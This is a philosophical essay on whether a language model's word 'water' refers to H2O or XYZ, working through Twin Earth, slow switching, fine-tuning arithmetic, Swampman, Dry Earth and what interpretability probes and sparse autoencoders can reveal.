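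Oscar can't detect the change. *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (Kraay 2002) quotes Burge's 1988 version, in which a person moves back and forth between the planets for decades before anyone tells him. If then asked when he moved, he couldn't pick out his periods on Twin Earth by comparing his memories of them.

Moving between real countries may also change what a person means by a word. In Peter Ludlow's example, the names "chicory" and "endive" are swapped between Britain and the United States, so each country uses "chicory" for the salad plant the other calls "endive". A British cook who can't tell the plants apart might move to America and, over the years, come to mean by "chicory" what she used to mean by "endive".

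### Does Oscar know what he is thinking?

People normally know what they are thinking without looking for evidence. Externalism seems to threaten this, because if the content of Oscar's thought depends on which liquid he has lived with, he might have to analyse the liquid to find out what he thinks.

Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, considers this argument too quick. You can know that there is a dime in your hand without being able to tell it from every conceivable counterfeit, because you only have to rule out the possibilities that matter in your situation. But for someone who actually keeps moving between the planets, the possibility that he is thinking about XYZ does matter, and he can't rule it out by introspection.

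Some externalists reply that nobody is actually moved between Earth and Twin Earth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory McCulloch thinks they can't dismiss these moves as fiction while relying on Twin Earth, which is fiction too. This seems unfair to them, because Twin Earth only has to be possible to show that duplicates can differ in what they mean, whereas what a person knows depends on what is likely around them. The reply would fail for models anyway, because engineers fine-tune them all the time.

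Burge's reply applies even to people who move between the planets. When Oscar judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", the judgement contains the thought it describes. If the thought is about XYZ, so is the judgement, so he can't be wrong about which liquid he is thinking of. Gibbons's *Externalism and Knowledge of Content* (1996) explains why this is more than luck. Someone who sees a duck on a pond full of lifelike decoys may not know that it is a duck, because he would have believed the same of a decoy. But if Oscar had been thinking about the other liquid, he would have correctly judged that he was thinking about that one.

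Boghossian has a further argument, about memory. In the form that Ludlow gave it, slightly reworded, it runs as follows.

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knows before the switch he also knows after it.
2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. After the switch, Oscar doesn't know that he once thought that water is wet.
4. So Oscar didn't know this before the switch either.

The third step assumes that Oscar has lost his old concept and can now think only about XYZ. Ludlow accepts this but rejects the first step. He says that memory gives us information about the past in terms that suit our present surroundings. Oscar once believed that he could drown in water, and from memory he now believes that he can drown in XYZ, which is just as useful. Kraay objects that this belief isn't a memory of anything Oscar thought on Earth, so Ludlow answers the argument only by giving up such memories.

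Anthony Brueckner rejects the second step because he thinks losing the concept is a way of forgetting. Kraay doubts that it is, because if a botched brain operation destroyed a patient's memories, we wouldn't say that the patient had merely forgotten them.

Burge and Gibbons reject the third step. They think life on Twin Earth gives Oscar a new concept without removing the old one, so he can still remember his thoughts about H2O. Gibbons finds it easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a concept, but not how it could remove one. Kraay prefers this reply because it preserves memory, though he admits that neither side has scientific evidence about what happens to the old concept. Even if Burge and Gibbons are right, Oscar can know each thought only as he has it, and he can't tell his thoughts about H2O from his thoughts about XYZ by introspection.

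### Fine-tuning on text of the same kind

Fine-tuning is a better analogy for Oscar's stay than simply using the Earth model on Twin Earth. Using the model there leaves its weights unchanged, however many conversations it has about XYZ, whereas fine-tuning updates them on what people on Twin Earth wrote.

Suppose that the new books follow the same statistical pattern as the model's original corpus, so every phrase is as common in one as in the other. Suppose also that the original training succeeded completely, and the model's weights make its average penalty as small as it can be. The slope of the average penalty with respect to any weight is then zero, as it is for the height of the ground at the bottom of a valley. The average penalty on Twin Earth's text depends on the weights in exactly the same way, because the text has the same pattern. If r is the size of the training steps, then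 for every weight

average change per step = −r × (slope on Twin Earth's text) = −r × (slope on Earth's text) = 0

Individual sentences still push the weights around. Take a model with one weight, w, whose only job is to predict the word after "the water was". On both planets, "cold" follows 60 per cent of the time and "warm" follows the rest. The model gives "cold" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

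and after the original training p is 0.6. When "cold" occurs, training raises w by r(1 − p), and when "warm" occurs, it lowers w by rp. With r = 0.01, "cold" raises the weight by 0.004 and "warm" lowers it by 0.006. Ten sentences typically include six with "cold" and four with "warm", and the changes cancel:

6 × 0.004 − 4 × 0.006 = 0

If the program processes these ten sentences as a single batch, the weight doesn't change. If it processes them one at a time, the weight fluctuates, and in a long run with steps of this size, p would mostly stay between 57 and 63 per cent. Fresh text from Earth would cause the same fluctuation.

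Real models are a long way from this ideal. Engineers usually run out of time or money before the penalty reaches its minimum, so more text of the same kind would still improve the model. A corpus is also only a sample. If the Earth corpus had contained ten sentences, seven of them with "cold", the original training would have set p to 0.7, and new text from either planet would pull it towards 0.6.

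These departures change the weights, but none of them depends on which planet the new text came from. If one engineer fine-tunes a copy of the Earth model on a new book from Earth, and another fine-tunes a copy on the book's word-for-word counterpart from Twin Earth, both copies will change in exactly the same way. The resulting models are duplicates, even though one was trained only on text from Earth and the other on text from both planets.

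### Can text that changes nothing change the meaning?

The batch of ten sentences that left the weight unchanged is awkward for an externalist who thinks that enough fine-tuning switches the reference of "water". Such an externalist seems committed to saying that the reference can change while every number in the model stays the same.

An internalist will find it absurd that "water" could change its meaning while the weights stay the same. An externalist already accepts that the Earth and Twin Earth models refer to different things despite having identical weights, but fine-tuning raises a new difficulty about causes. H2O helped shape how people on Earth use "water". If the Twin Earth text left the weights exactly as they were, it's hard to see what effect the text had.

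A Twin Earth editor might check an Earth encyclopedia's entry on water against the liquid in the local lakes, find nothing to correct and reprint it unchanged. Readers of the new edition would be right to take the entry as being about XYZ, because the editor's observations now support it. Fine-tuning similarly tests a model's weights against Twin Earth text, and would have changed them if the text had been different. But the editor understands what she is endorsing and the training program doesn't, so the comparison depends on the engineers, who chose the text so that the model would go on using words as the text does.

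The comparison is more convincing for a long fine-tuning run than for one of ten sentences. We could use Evans's idea of a dominant source to decide how long the run must be but, as with the mixed model, the answer depends on how we measure dominance. If we count sentences, and the one-weight model trained on a million from Earth, Twin Earth becomes the dominant source once the model has trained on more than a million from there.

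Twin Earth text becomes the main influence much sooner if we instead ask which text is responsible for the weight's present value. Near p = 0.6, each new sentence removes about 0.24 per cent of the influence of everything before it, because the weight drifts back towards the value that fits the new text. Half of Earth's influence has gone after 289 sentences, and less than a tenth of one per cent remains after 3,000. By then, fine-tuning from a different starting weight would have led to almost the same value.

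A large model wouldn't lose the influence of old text so quickly or evenly, partly because engineers often use smaller steps for fine-tuning. A common word such as "water" would appear in nearly every chapter of the new text, while the name of an obscure village might not appear at all. If a word's reference depends on which text influenced the model's use of it, different words in the same model would switch reference at different times.

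### Two copies, one of them fine-tuned

Suppose a company makes two copies of the Earth model, leaves copy A alone and fine-tunes copy B on Twin Earth text for a long time. By luck, B's weights end up exactly where they started. A user on Twin Earth fills a glass with XYZ, and both copies reply "There is water in this glass". If the fine-tuning has changed the meaning of B's "water" from H2O to XYZ, B's reply is true and A's is false.

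No test could distinguish the copies. Engineers can combine models by averaging their weights. Averaging these two would produce the same weights again, and the resulting model's history would include both copies.

If fine-tuning happens to return B to its original weights, an externalist should treat the run like any other of the same length, and not assume that B's word still refers to H2O. B might have ended up with the same weights after a billion steps, by which time the original corpus would no longer have any influence on them. If slightly different weights would have meant that the word had switched reference, it would be odd for it to keep its old reference only because the final weights happened to match the original ones.

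### Replacement, addition or something in between

Philosophers who agree that the switch affects Oscar's word disagree about how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the default view is that the new concept replaces the old one. Burge and Gibbons think Oscar ends up with both. Others suggest he acquires a single concept that covers both liquids, or that it's indeterminate which concept he expresses.

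The usual objection to replacement is that it turns true memories into false ones. If Oscar's "water" now always refers to XYZ, then "As a child, I thought that water was delicious" means that he had childhood thoughts about XYZ, which he never had.

This objection is weaker for a language model. Oscar's word "I" still refers to a man who grew up on Earth, so his memory becomes false. A model has no childhood memories. Suppose it learned from an Earth book that Captain Cook's casks held water, and fine-tuning then switched the reference of both "Cook" and "water". The sentence would now be about Twin Earth's Cook and XYZ, and it would still be true. It would become false only if "water" switched and "Cook" didn't, which could happen if the new books often mention water but rarely mention Cook.

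Gibbons defends addition with an example about two cousins. You have two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of your family. They look alike, and you think they are one man. At dinner with your mother's relatives, you remember seeing Vinnie dance at a wedding and say "Vinnie sure can dance". You say the same thing to your father's relatives, remembering the other Vinnie at a party. Everything about the conversations suggests that you referred to a different man each time, although your thoughts about them play the same role in your mind.

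A model's sentences can similarly have different sources. Suppose the Earth corpus lacked a book about a village flood, and the model learned about the flood from Twin Earth's copy during fine-tuning. If the model writes that the water rose as high as the church door, it's reasonable to say that "water" refers to XYZ in that sentence, even if it still refers to H2O elsewhere in the model's output. Engineers could check the source by repeating the fine-tuning without the book and seeing whether the model still produced the sentence.

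Most of what a model writes about water has no such source. The model would still write "Water quenches thirst" if any one book were removed from its training text, and text from both planets supports the sentence. Gibbons accepts that many thoughts about the cousins are unclear in the same way, such as a belief that Vinnie is a lawyer based partly on evidence about each man. Addition doesn't help with these sentences. Partial reference, which gave the best account of the mixed model, does better.

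Addition also makes some ordinary reasoning go wrong. In Ludlow's example, Oscar falls into some XYZ after the switch. He reasons that he is thinking that water is wet, that he thought so once before on Earth, and that he has therefore thought it at least twice. If his memory preserves the old concept, "water" changes reference partway through the argument and the conclusion doesn't follow. Kraay accepts this result because people do make such mistakes, as when someone counts Venus twice, once as the evening star and once as the morning star.

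### Rules for deciding

An example from Jane Heal shows how hard it is to choose between these views. Oscar says that water is all he drinks now, but that years ago he drank water with gin. You could argue that the first "water" refers to XYZ, because that's what he drinks now, and that the second must refer to the same thing because he is comparing the two. But you could equally start with the second, which reports a memory of H2O, and conclude that the first must match it. A fine-tuned model could raise the same puzzle by telling a user on Twin Earth that the water in his glass is the same stuff that filled Cook's casks.

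Heal's own account of the switch relies on the familiar examples that set the standard for "water" on Putnam's theory, such as the contents of the bath or the local river. During Oscar's first days on Twin Earth, his examples would come from both planets. The switch happens when examples from Twin Earth have taken over, which requires him to remember particular samples and recognise them again.

A text-only model has never recognised a sample of anything. The nearest equivalents are the rivers and wells described in its training text, but relying on them is circular. To know whether "Thames" in the model's output refers to a river of H2O or of XYZ, we need to know whether "Thames" has switched its meaning, and we have no better evidence about that than about "water".

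Sanford Goldberg proposes interpreting speakers by their current surroundings unless something counts against it. Exceptions include speakers who have only just moved and speakers who intend to report a particular event that took place on Earth. To decide whether the second exception applies, he suggests asking what the speaker would say if told about the switch. If Oscar would insist that he meant the stuff he mixed with gin years ago, we should take him to mean H2O.

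This test doesn't work for the fine-tuned model. If we tell it about the switch and ask what it meant, it will give any answer with the same probability as a duplicate trained only on Earth text. So whether it disavows the Twin Earth interpretation doesn't depend on whether it has a Twin Earth history.

Goldberg's other exception is more useful because it only requires knowing how recent the move is. After a short period of fine-tuning, "water" should still refer to H2O, as it does in Oscar's first week after the move. As the model trains on more of the new text, "water" in general statements comes to refer partly to each liquid, and eventually to XYZ. Statements traceable to a single source can keep that source's reference. As with Oscar, the switch has no exact point at which it is complete.

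### When the new text is different

Engineers usually fine-tune a model on text that differs from its original corpus because they want the model to change. If the Earth model was trained on modern text and the new books include Twin Earth's chemistry, the average update to the weights is no longer zero. Suppose the model originally gave "H2O" a probability of 99 per cent after "water consists of". If every new book continues the phrase with "XYZ", each occurrence lowers that probability, and eventually the model will state the new formula.

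The model's output about water now matches what Twin Earth's chemists say, which could be evidence either that the word has switched meaning or that the output is mistaken. Suppose hoaxers on Earth print thousands of leaflets claiming that water consists of XYZ, and by chance the wording is the same as in genuine leaflets from Twin Earth. Engineers fine-tune one copy of the Earth model on the hoax leaflets and another on the genuine ones.

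| Text used for fine-tuning | Change in the weights | What "water" refers to, if the new text fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| More Earth text of the same kind | small | H2O |
| Twin Earth text of the same kind | small | XYZ |
| Hoax leaflets from Earth | large | H2O |
| Genuine leaflets from Twin Earth | large | XYZ |

The two models that trained on leaflets have the same weights because they trained on identical files. Both output "water is XYZ." The model that trained on the hoax has learned a falsehood about H2O, because the hoaxers were lying about H2O. If the new text fixes reference, the other model has learned a truth about XYZ. We cannot distinguish the two models by measuring how far their weights moved or what they now output.

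Finding a trace inside the model of when it learned something wouldn't help either. Suppose engineers discover a pattern in the activations that marks facts from the most recent training. They could use it to tell that the formula XYZ came from the leaflets, but both models would have the same pattern.

Large changes in the weights needn't affect the reference of "water". If engineers trained a model on British books and then fine-tuned it on American ones, its spelling, idioms and manners would all shift, but "water" would still refer to H2O. The reference of "chicory" might change, though. If American recipes for braising use "endive" where British ones use "chicory", a model can learn the new usage from them. It would learn much less from a text that only included "chicory" on a shopping list.

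### Could a model report its own switch?

Suppose an engineer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fine-tune the Earth model on new books from Earth or on their exact counterparts from Twin Earth. She then asks the model whether its later training came from Twin Earth. The weights are the same either way, so the model has the same probability q of answering yes. The chance that its answer is correct is

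½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

This holds for every value of q. Training the model to report its history more carefully couldn't help, unless that training included information about which books the engineer used.

The model does better if the two planets' texts differ. It might notice and report that its information about water comes in two versions, one with H2O and one with XYZ. This would be a real discovery about its training text, but it would not show that the meaning of "water" had changed, because the model trained on the hoax would make the same report.

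Oscar is in a similar position. Goldberg argues that once Oscar learns that he may have moved, he can see two interpretations of his own words but has nothing inside him to decide between them. Someone else can tell him which planet he is on, just as an engineer can tell the model in a prompt.

If a model's words refer at all, then a fine-tuned model that writes "By 'water' I mean water" is right whatever its history, because the word has the same reference both times. This is the counterpart of Burge's self-verifying judgement. A reader can't learn from the sentence which liquid the word refers to, but could learn it from the engineers' record of which books they used. Burge also credits Oscar with knowledge because Oscar is thinking the thought he describes, whereas a model can produce a true sentence of this form whether or not it thinks anything.

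## Would the same weights mean anything without a training history?

The Earth model, the mixed model and the fine-tuned models were all trained on text that somebody wrote, and externalists use that history to work out what "water" refers to in each of them. To see how much depends on the history, we can imagine a model with the same weights but no training history. The philosopher Donald Davidson described the human version of this case in 1987.

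### Swampman

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the matter there forms a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman greets Davidson's friends by name and talks about his childhood, though he has never met them, had a childhood or drunk a glass of water.

Davidson accepted that Swampman's thoughts would have no content. Many philosophers find this unbelievable, and Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, calls them "Swampman intuitionists". They use Swampman mainly to argue against teleosemantics, the theory that a state represents whatever a history of selection has given it the function of tracking.

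*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) gives the standard example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Frogs see as they do because it helped their ancestors catch flies. The state that triggers the tongue therefore represents a fly, and the frog has made a mistake. If the state represented whatever caused it, the frog could never be wrong.

Lalor explains with an example about hearts why this is bad news for Swampman. A man has a heart attack, and at that moment an exact duplicate of him appears, also clutching his chest. The man's heart is failing to do what evolution selected hearts to do. The duplicate's organ has no such task, so there is nothing wrong with it. The same reasoning about thoughts gives this argument:

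1. A state has content only if there are standards by which it can be right or wrong.
2. No such standards apply to something without a history.
3. So Swampman's states have no content.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two of the theory's defenders, think that even learning couldn't give Swampman meaningful thoughts, because learning has to build on abilities that evolution has already given a function. Neander says he could acquire only "replica-beliefs".

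### Three ways to reply

Some philosophers accept the result. David Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H2O. He argues that imagining Swampman is no more reason to give up a good theory of representation than imagining XYZ is to give up that discovery. This won't persuade people who think that XYZ is water. Fred Dretske imagines a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota. The needle on its fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but Dretske thinks it doesn't represent the fuel level, because nothing gave it that function.

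*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends the same conclusion by comparing Swampman's brain to a rock that happens to have the same shape as Davidson's house. The rock doesn't represent the house, but it is accurate, so a hiker could use it to work out where the back door is. Swampman's brain is accurate in the same way, so we can describe him as wanting to see his mother and predict what he will do. If Davidson takes an elm for a beech, we can ask which kind of tree shaped his concept. But nothing shaped Swampman's, so if he makes the same mistake, we can't say whether he has a false belief about elms or about beeches.

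Others think that Swampman soon acquires content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the view of Nicholas Shea, who drops many of teleosemantics' requirements about evolution but accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content. Lalor thinks a single act may be enough to change this. If Swampman waves at a fly buzzing around him and follows it with his eyes, the states that control his hand are by then about the fly. But if he were moved from planet to planet, each with its own fly look-alike, too quickly to complete any act, his states would be about none of them.

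Lalor also argues for a looser condition on history. Evolution and learning both match a creature's states to its surroundings, and he argues that any other process that does this would also meet the condition. He imagines a process that carries creatures from planet to planet and leaves each one where it fits. It would leave Swampman on Earth because he can breathe the air, see the flies and talk to the locals. Swampman's body would still have formed by accident, but the process would explain why it matches its surroundings.

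### A file of random numbers

A swamp model is a set of random numbers that happens to equal a trained model's weights. Small ones are easy to produce by chance. If the one-weight model described earlier stores its weight in 16 bits, a random draw has one chance in 65,536 of matching it. For a model the size of OPEN-1B, with 1.61 billion weights stored the same way, the chance would be one in a number with more than 7.7 billion digits.

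The thought experiment works even though a random file is very unlikely to match the Earth model's weights, but it matters why someone has the file. If an engineer generates random files until one matches those weights, and keeps it because it matches, she has copied the Earth model, though very slowly. If she has no trained model to compare with and keeps whichever random file best predicts Earth's books, she is doing a crude form of training, since different books would have led her to keep a different file.

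*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares ordinary training to natural selection but notes that mutations are random, whereas training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. The engineer's method is therefore closer to evolution than ordinary training is. The file counts as a swamp model only if nobody chose it for what it does.

Swampman can act on his own, but a file does nothing until someone runs it as the weights of a particular architecture with a tokenizer. If the tokenizer swapped "water" and "gin", the same weights would output "gin" in place of "water". So let us suppose that a power surge fills a disk with the same numbers as the Earth model's weights, and that someone runs them with that model's architecture and tokenizer.

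### What the swamp model lacks

The swamp model gives every answer with the same probability as the Earth model. If meaning depends only on internal states, the swamp model's words mean whatever the trained twins' words have in common. But under one proposal about this shared content, "water" picks out the liquid that led people to write the word in the model's training text. The swamp model had no training text, so under this proposal its word "water" picks out nothing.

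Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, propose two conditions for a model's states to be about the world without a human interpreter. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. No writer affected the swamp model's weights, and no process selected them, so the model fails both conditions.

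The Earth model may not do much better on the selection condition. Its training rewarded correct predictions of the next word, and whether a prediction is correct depends on the text, not on rivers. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which people rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Success then depends partly on what the world is like, but the Earth model has had no such fine-tuning.

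In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board position, because this improves its predictions. Rivers and glasses are less tidy than a board game, and it is harder to show that training selected states for tracking them.

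Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage of training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when models already write impressive text before it. This objection isn't decisive, because the condition concerns what counts as success, and a short stage of training can change that without adding much ability. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious doubt by arguing that before fine-tuning a model's activations represent only which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then directs them towards human beliefs. On this view, the activations of the Earth model and the Twin Earth model represent the same patterns in text, and those of the swamp model represent nothing.

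The swamp model also has no standard of success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) presents the idea that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind in the system's past helped create or reinforce the behaviour that led to it. If the Earth model continues "she was thirsty and drank a glass of" with "sand", this is a failure, because training penalised such predictions. The swamp model is just as likely to write "sand", but nothing in its past makes that a failure.

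Grindrod thinks these theories of mental states are the wrong ones to use, because the question is whether a model's output is a meaningful use of a language that already exists. He considers two accounts of such use that don't have to mention intentions. One adapts Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the thing named, and consumers, who rely on information that producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On this account, a language model is only ever a consumer, but consumers still use words in the full sense.

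On the other account, Millikan's, a word survives because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and a new use belongs to the word's lineage if that usefulness helps to explain why the word appeared again. The ant's trail fails this test because it has the shape of a word only by coincidence. In Grindrod's view, a large language model passes because training made it sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word.

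The swamp model fails on both accounts. It holds the same information as the Earth model but didn't get it from anyone, and the usefulness of "water" to English speakers had no part in producing its weights. Grindrod also excludes models that look back only one word, since they are unlikely to capture why people used a word. The three-sentence counting model described earlier is one of these, and it has a good history, so on Grindrod's view a model needs more than a history for its words to have meaning.

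### Talking to the swamp model

Suppose someone on Earth types "I have just filled a glass. What is in it?" and the swamp model replies "Water". The word wasn't in the prompt, so the model can't have taken it from the user. But several things could now connect it with H2O.

Grindrod mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that later events can settle what a word referred to. If the user answers "Yes, from the kitchen tap", the user has treated the model's reply as being about H2O, and on this proposal that may be enough to make it about H2O.

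Another possible source of meaning is the purpose for which someone set the model up. Sceptics compare a language model's output to the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation resembling a face that the politician Daniel Webster interpreted as a sculpture by God. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees that a model's names aren't connected to human chains of communication, but argues that its output can still have meaning because of its designers' intentions. Nobody designed the swamp model's weights, but whoever turned the file into a chatbot for English speakers did so for a purpose, much as a guide can make a rock into a signpost by telling walkers to turn left at it.

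The prompt might also help give the model's words meaning. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a real but temporary form of learning, although the weights don't change. If a user described three liquids, named each correctly and then described a fourth, the examples would set a standard for whether the model's answer was right. Millikan and Neander could object that the swamp model's ability to learn from examples is an accident, so what it does only resembles learning. Their objection seems weaker here than for Swampman, because the standard comes from the user, whose words have an ordinary history.

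Long use would give the file something closer to a history. Suppose a company on Earth keeps running the file and copies it to more machines because customers find its answers about plumbing reliable. The file now survives for a reason, which is what Lalor requires. A critic could object that the company selected the whole file, not the particular states that deal with "water". Lalor considers a similar objection about a race of swampmen who reproduce, which is that evolution normally selects one trait at a time. He replies that selecting a whole creature at once is unusual but still genuine selection.

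If use gives the swamp model's "water" a referent, that referent depends on where people use the model. The company's customers on Earth judge the model's answers by their experience of H2O, whereas customers on Twin Earth would judge them by their experience of XYZ. The swamp model's "water", like the mixed model's, has no earlier referent for a new one to replace.

Further training would settle the matter more firmly. With enough new sentences, the one-weight model's starting value stops mattering, so the sentences, not the accident, would explain the weight's present value. But if the starting value was already right, the weight may end up exactly where it began. Søgaard's complaint about a chatbot that gains understanding while its weights stay the same applies fully here. The model would go from meaning nothing to meaning something, and only the explanation of its weight would change.

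### Between training and accident

Engineers already get weights in ways that fall between ordinary training and the chance formation of Davidson's Swampman. A useful test is whether the weights would have differed if people had written different text.

| Where the weights came from | Different text, different weights? | Where the history of "water" leads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Earth model's file | yes | H2O |
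| Model distilled from the Earth model | yes | H2O |
| Average of a model trained on Earth and one trained on Twin Earth | yes | both liquids |
| Output of a network that trained on Earth's text | yes | H2O |
| Random numbers kept because they predict Earth's books | yes | H2O |
| Model distilled from a swamp model | no | an accident |
| Swamp model | no | nowhere |

A copied file is the easiest case. Copying software reproduces whatever numbers the original contains, so the copy depends on the training text exactly as the original does.

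In distillation, a "student" model trains to match the output of a "teacher" model, instead of or as well as training on human-written text. If the teacher gives "water" a probability of 0.83 in some sentence, training penalises the student for giving it a different probability. The student may never see human-written text, but the teacher's probabilities came from such text, so the teacher is one more link in the causal chain between people's use of "water" and the student's.

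Averaging the weights of two models gives a set of weights that no training run produced. Each weight still depends on both parents' training, so the averaged model has both histories. If one parent was trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, the averaged model's "water" is in the same position as the mixed model's.

A network can also write another model's weights. Sakana AI's Text-to-LoRA, released in 2025, reads a description of a task and produces a small set of weight changes that adapts a language model to it. The network that writes the changes is trained, but the changes it writes for a new task may never have gone through any training themselves. According to teleosemantics, a heart has its function because its lineage went through natural selection, even though no individual heart did. By the same reasoning, written weights can inherit a function from the network that wrote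 them, at least for the kind of task it was trained on.

A model distilled from a swamp model does have a training history, since a full training run selected its weights for matching the teacher. Those weights could end up equal to the weights of a model distilled from the Earth model. But the first model's causal history goes back to a power surge that filled a disk with numbers, so its training never connected it to any liquid.

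### Dry Earth

The same thing can happen when humans wrote all the training text. In 1997, Boghossian described a planet called Dry Earth, where people use the word "water" just as we do, but the tasteless, odourless liquid they seem to see flowing in their rivers and taps is a complex hallucination. Such people presumably could not survive without water, but the comparison requires only their text. If that text matches ours, a model trained on it can have the same weights as the Earth model and the Twin Earth model.

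The Dry Earth model has the training history that the swamp model lacks. Its word "water" goes back through authors, books and conversations to the people who first used it, but there was no liquid for them to point at.

An externalist could say either that "water" on Dry Earth refers to nothing or that it applies to any liquid that fits the description people there would give, such as a tasteless, odourless liquid that flows in rivers and taps. The table shows what each answer implies if the models produce the sentence "There is water in this glass" about real liquids.

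| Model | What "water" applies to | Said of H2O | Said of XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth model | H2O | true | false |
| Twin Earth model | XYZ | false | true |
| Dry Earth model | whatever fits the description | true | true |
| Dry Earth model | nothing | not true | not true |

Boghossian thinks the description is the right answer but that externalists aren't entitled to it. His argument runs as follows.

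1. If a word plays the same role in people's thinking in two places, it can't express a simple concept in one and a compound concept in the other.
2. Externalists have to say that "water" expresses a simple concept on Earth, because the Twin Earth argument fails if the word is just short for a description.
3. So they have to say that it expresses a simple concept on Dry Earth.
4. But a word that applies to exactly the liquids that fit a description expresses a compound concept.
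5. So externalists can't say that "water" on Dry Earth applies to exactly those liquids.

*Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* questions step 1, since an externalist may think the environment helps determine whether a concept is simple. It mainly disputes step 4. Someone could learn "bachelor" first, then learn "unmarried" as a word for bachelors and spinsters, and "male" as a word for bachelors and husbands. "Bachelor" would be a simple concept for her, although it applies to exactly the unmarried men. In the same way, "water" on Dry Earth could be simple and still apply to whatever fits the description.

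This reply suits the models well. Their internal states are identical, so if "water" is a simple concept in one of them, it is simple in all three, and the externalist can accept this and still give the word different referents. Oddly, though, the Dry Earth model's word would be correct for both H2O and XYZ, while the Earth model's would be correct only for H2O, even though the people who wrote the Dry Earth model's training text had never encountered any such liquid.

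The reply shows that externalists can choose the description, not that they have to. Kripke, by contrast, argued that even if we found animals that matched the unicorn stories exactly, they wouldn't be unicorns unless the stories were about them. Someone who agrees could say that neither H2O nor XYZ is what people on Dry Earth call "water". The word would still have a role in their language and in the model, and would still help predict what the people would say next or what the model would output.

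A corpus that ends in 1780 would contain a real word of this kind, "phlogiston", the name for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Chemists wrote about it at length, so a model trained on their books would learn to use the word competently. If the model wrote that charcoal is rich in phlogiston, it would be repeating a mistake that chemists had long accepted.

Dry Earth also tests the idea that fine-tuning for truthfulness connects a model with the world. People on Earth, Twin Earth and Dry Earth would all reward the answer "The lake is full of water" because they believe it, so fine-tuning could leave all three models with identical weights. In each case, fine-tuning brings the model into line with what the raters believe, as *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* suggests. H2O is part of the reason raters on Earth believe the answer, whereas raters on Dry Earth believe it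 even though the lake is empty.

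## What can interpretability tools read from the two models?

Engineers can look inside a language model far more closely than anyone can look inside Oscar. They can record every activation while the model reads a sentence, change a few of them and run the sentence again. Interpretability uses this access to explain what a model is doing in terms people can understand. If interpretability tools can show that something inside a model stands for water, they might also show whether it stands for H2O or XYZ.

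### How the tools work

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To train one for truth, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes, researchers give the model true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record the activations for the last token of each statement at one layer, or stage of the model's calculation, and subtract the average. They then look for numbers d₁, d₂ and so on that make the following score high for true statements and low for false ones:

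score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …)))

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. If there were only three, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's numbers were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the sum would be 1.5 and the score 0.82, meaning an estimated 82 per cent chance that the statement is true.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2024 classifier by Bürger and colleagues told clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe responds to truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some early truth probes failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark, who then built better datasets, thought these probes might have detected other features that correlated with truth in the training data.

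*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks Marks and Tegmark's probes by comparing them with a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. When both were trained on statements about which country a city is in and tested on negated statements about Spanish words, the wording classifier scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 96 and 99 per cent on two sizes of model. When both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the wording classifier got every answer wrong. The probe was right 7 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 55 per cent on the larger, so on the smaller model the probe was mostly tracking something other than truth.

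A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero. Each entry in the list is called a feature. Suppose a layer has two activations, 4 and 5, and the autoencoder has learned three features, which contribute (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1) per unit. It can rebuild (4, 5) as twice the first plus three times the second, leaving the third at zero.

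In the best-known case, from 2024, the autoencoder had 34 million features for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 were active at a time. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it.

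Interventions test whether a model uses what these tools find. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another intervention used a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, a probe could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the probe might have learned the rules itself and worked out the board from traces of the moves. So the researchers changed the activations for one square from the black pattern to the white one. The model then made moves that suited a white tile, which is good evidence that it was keeping track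 of the board.

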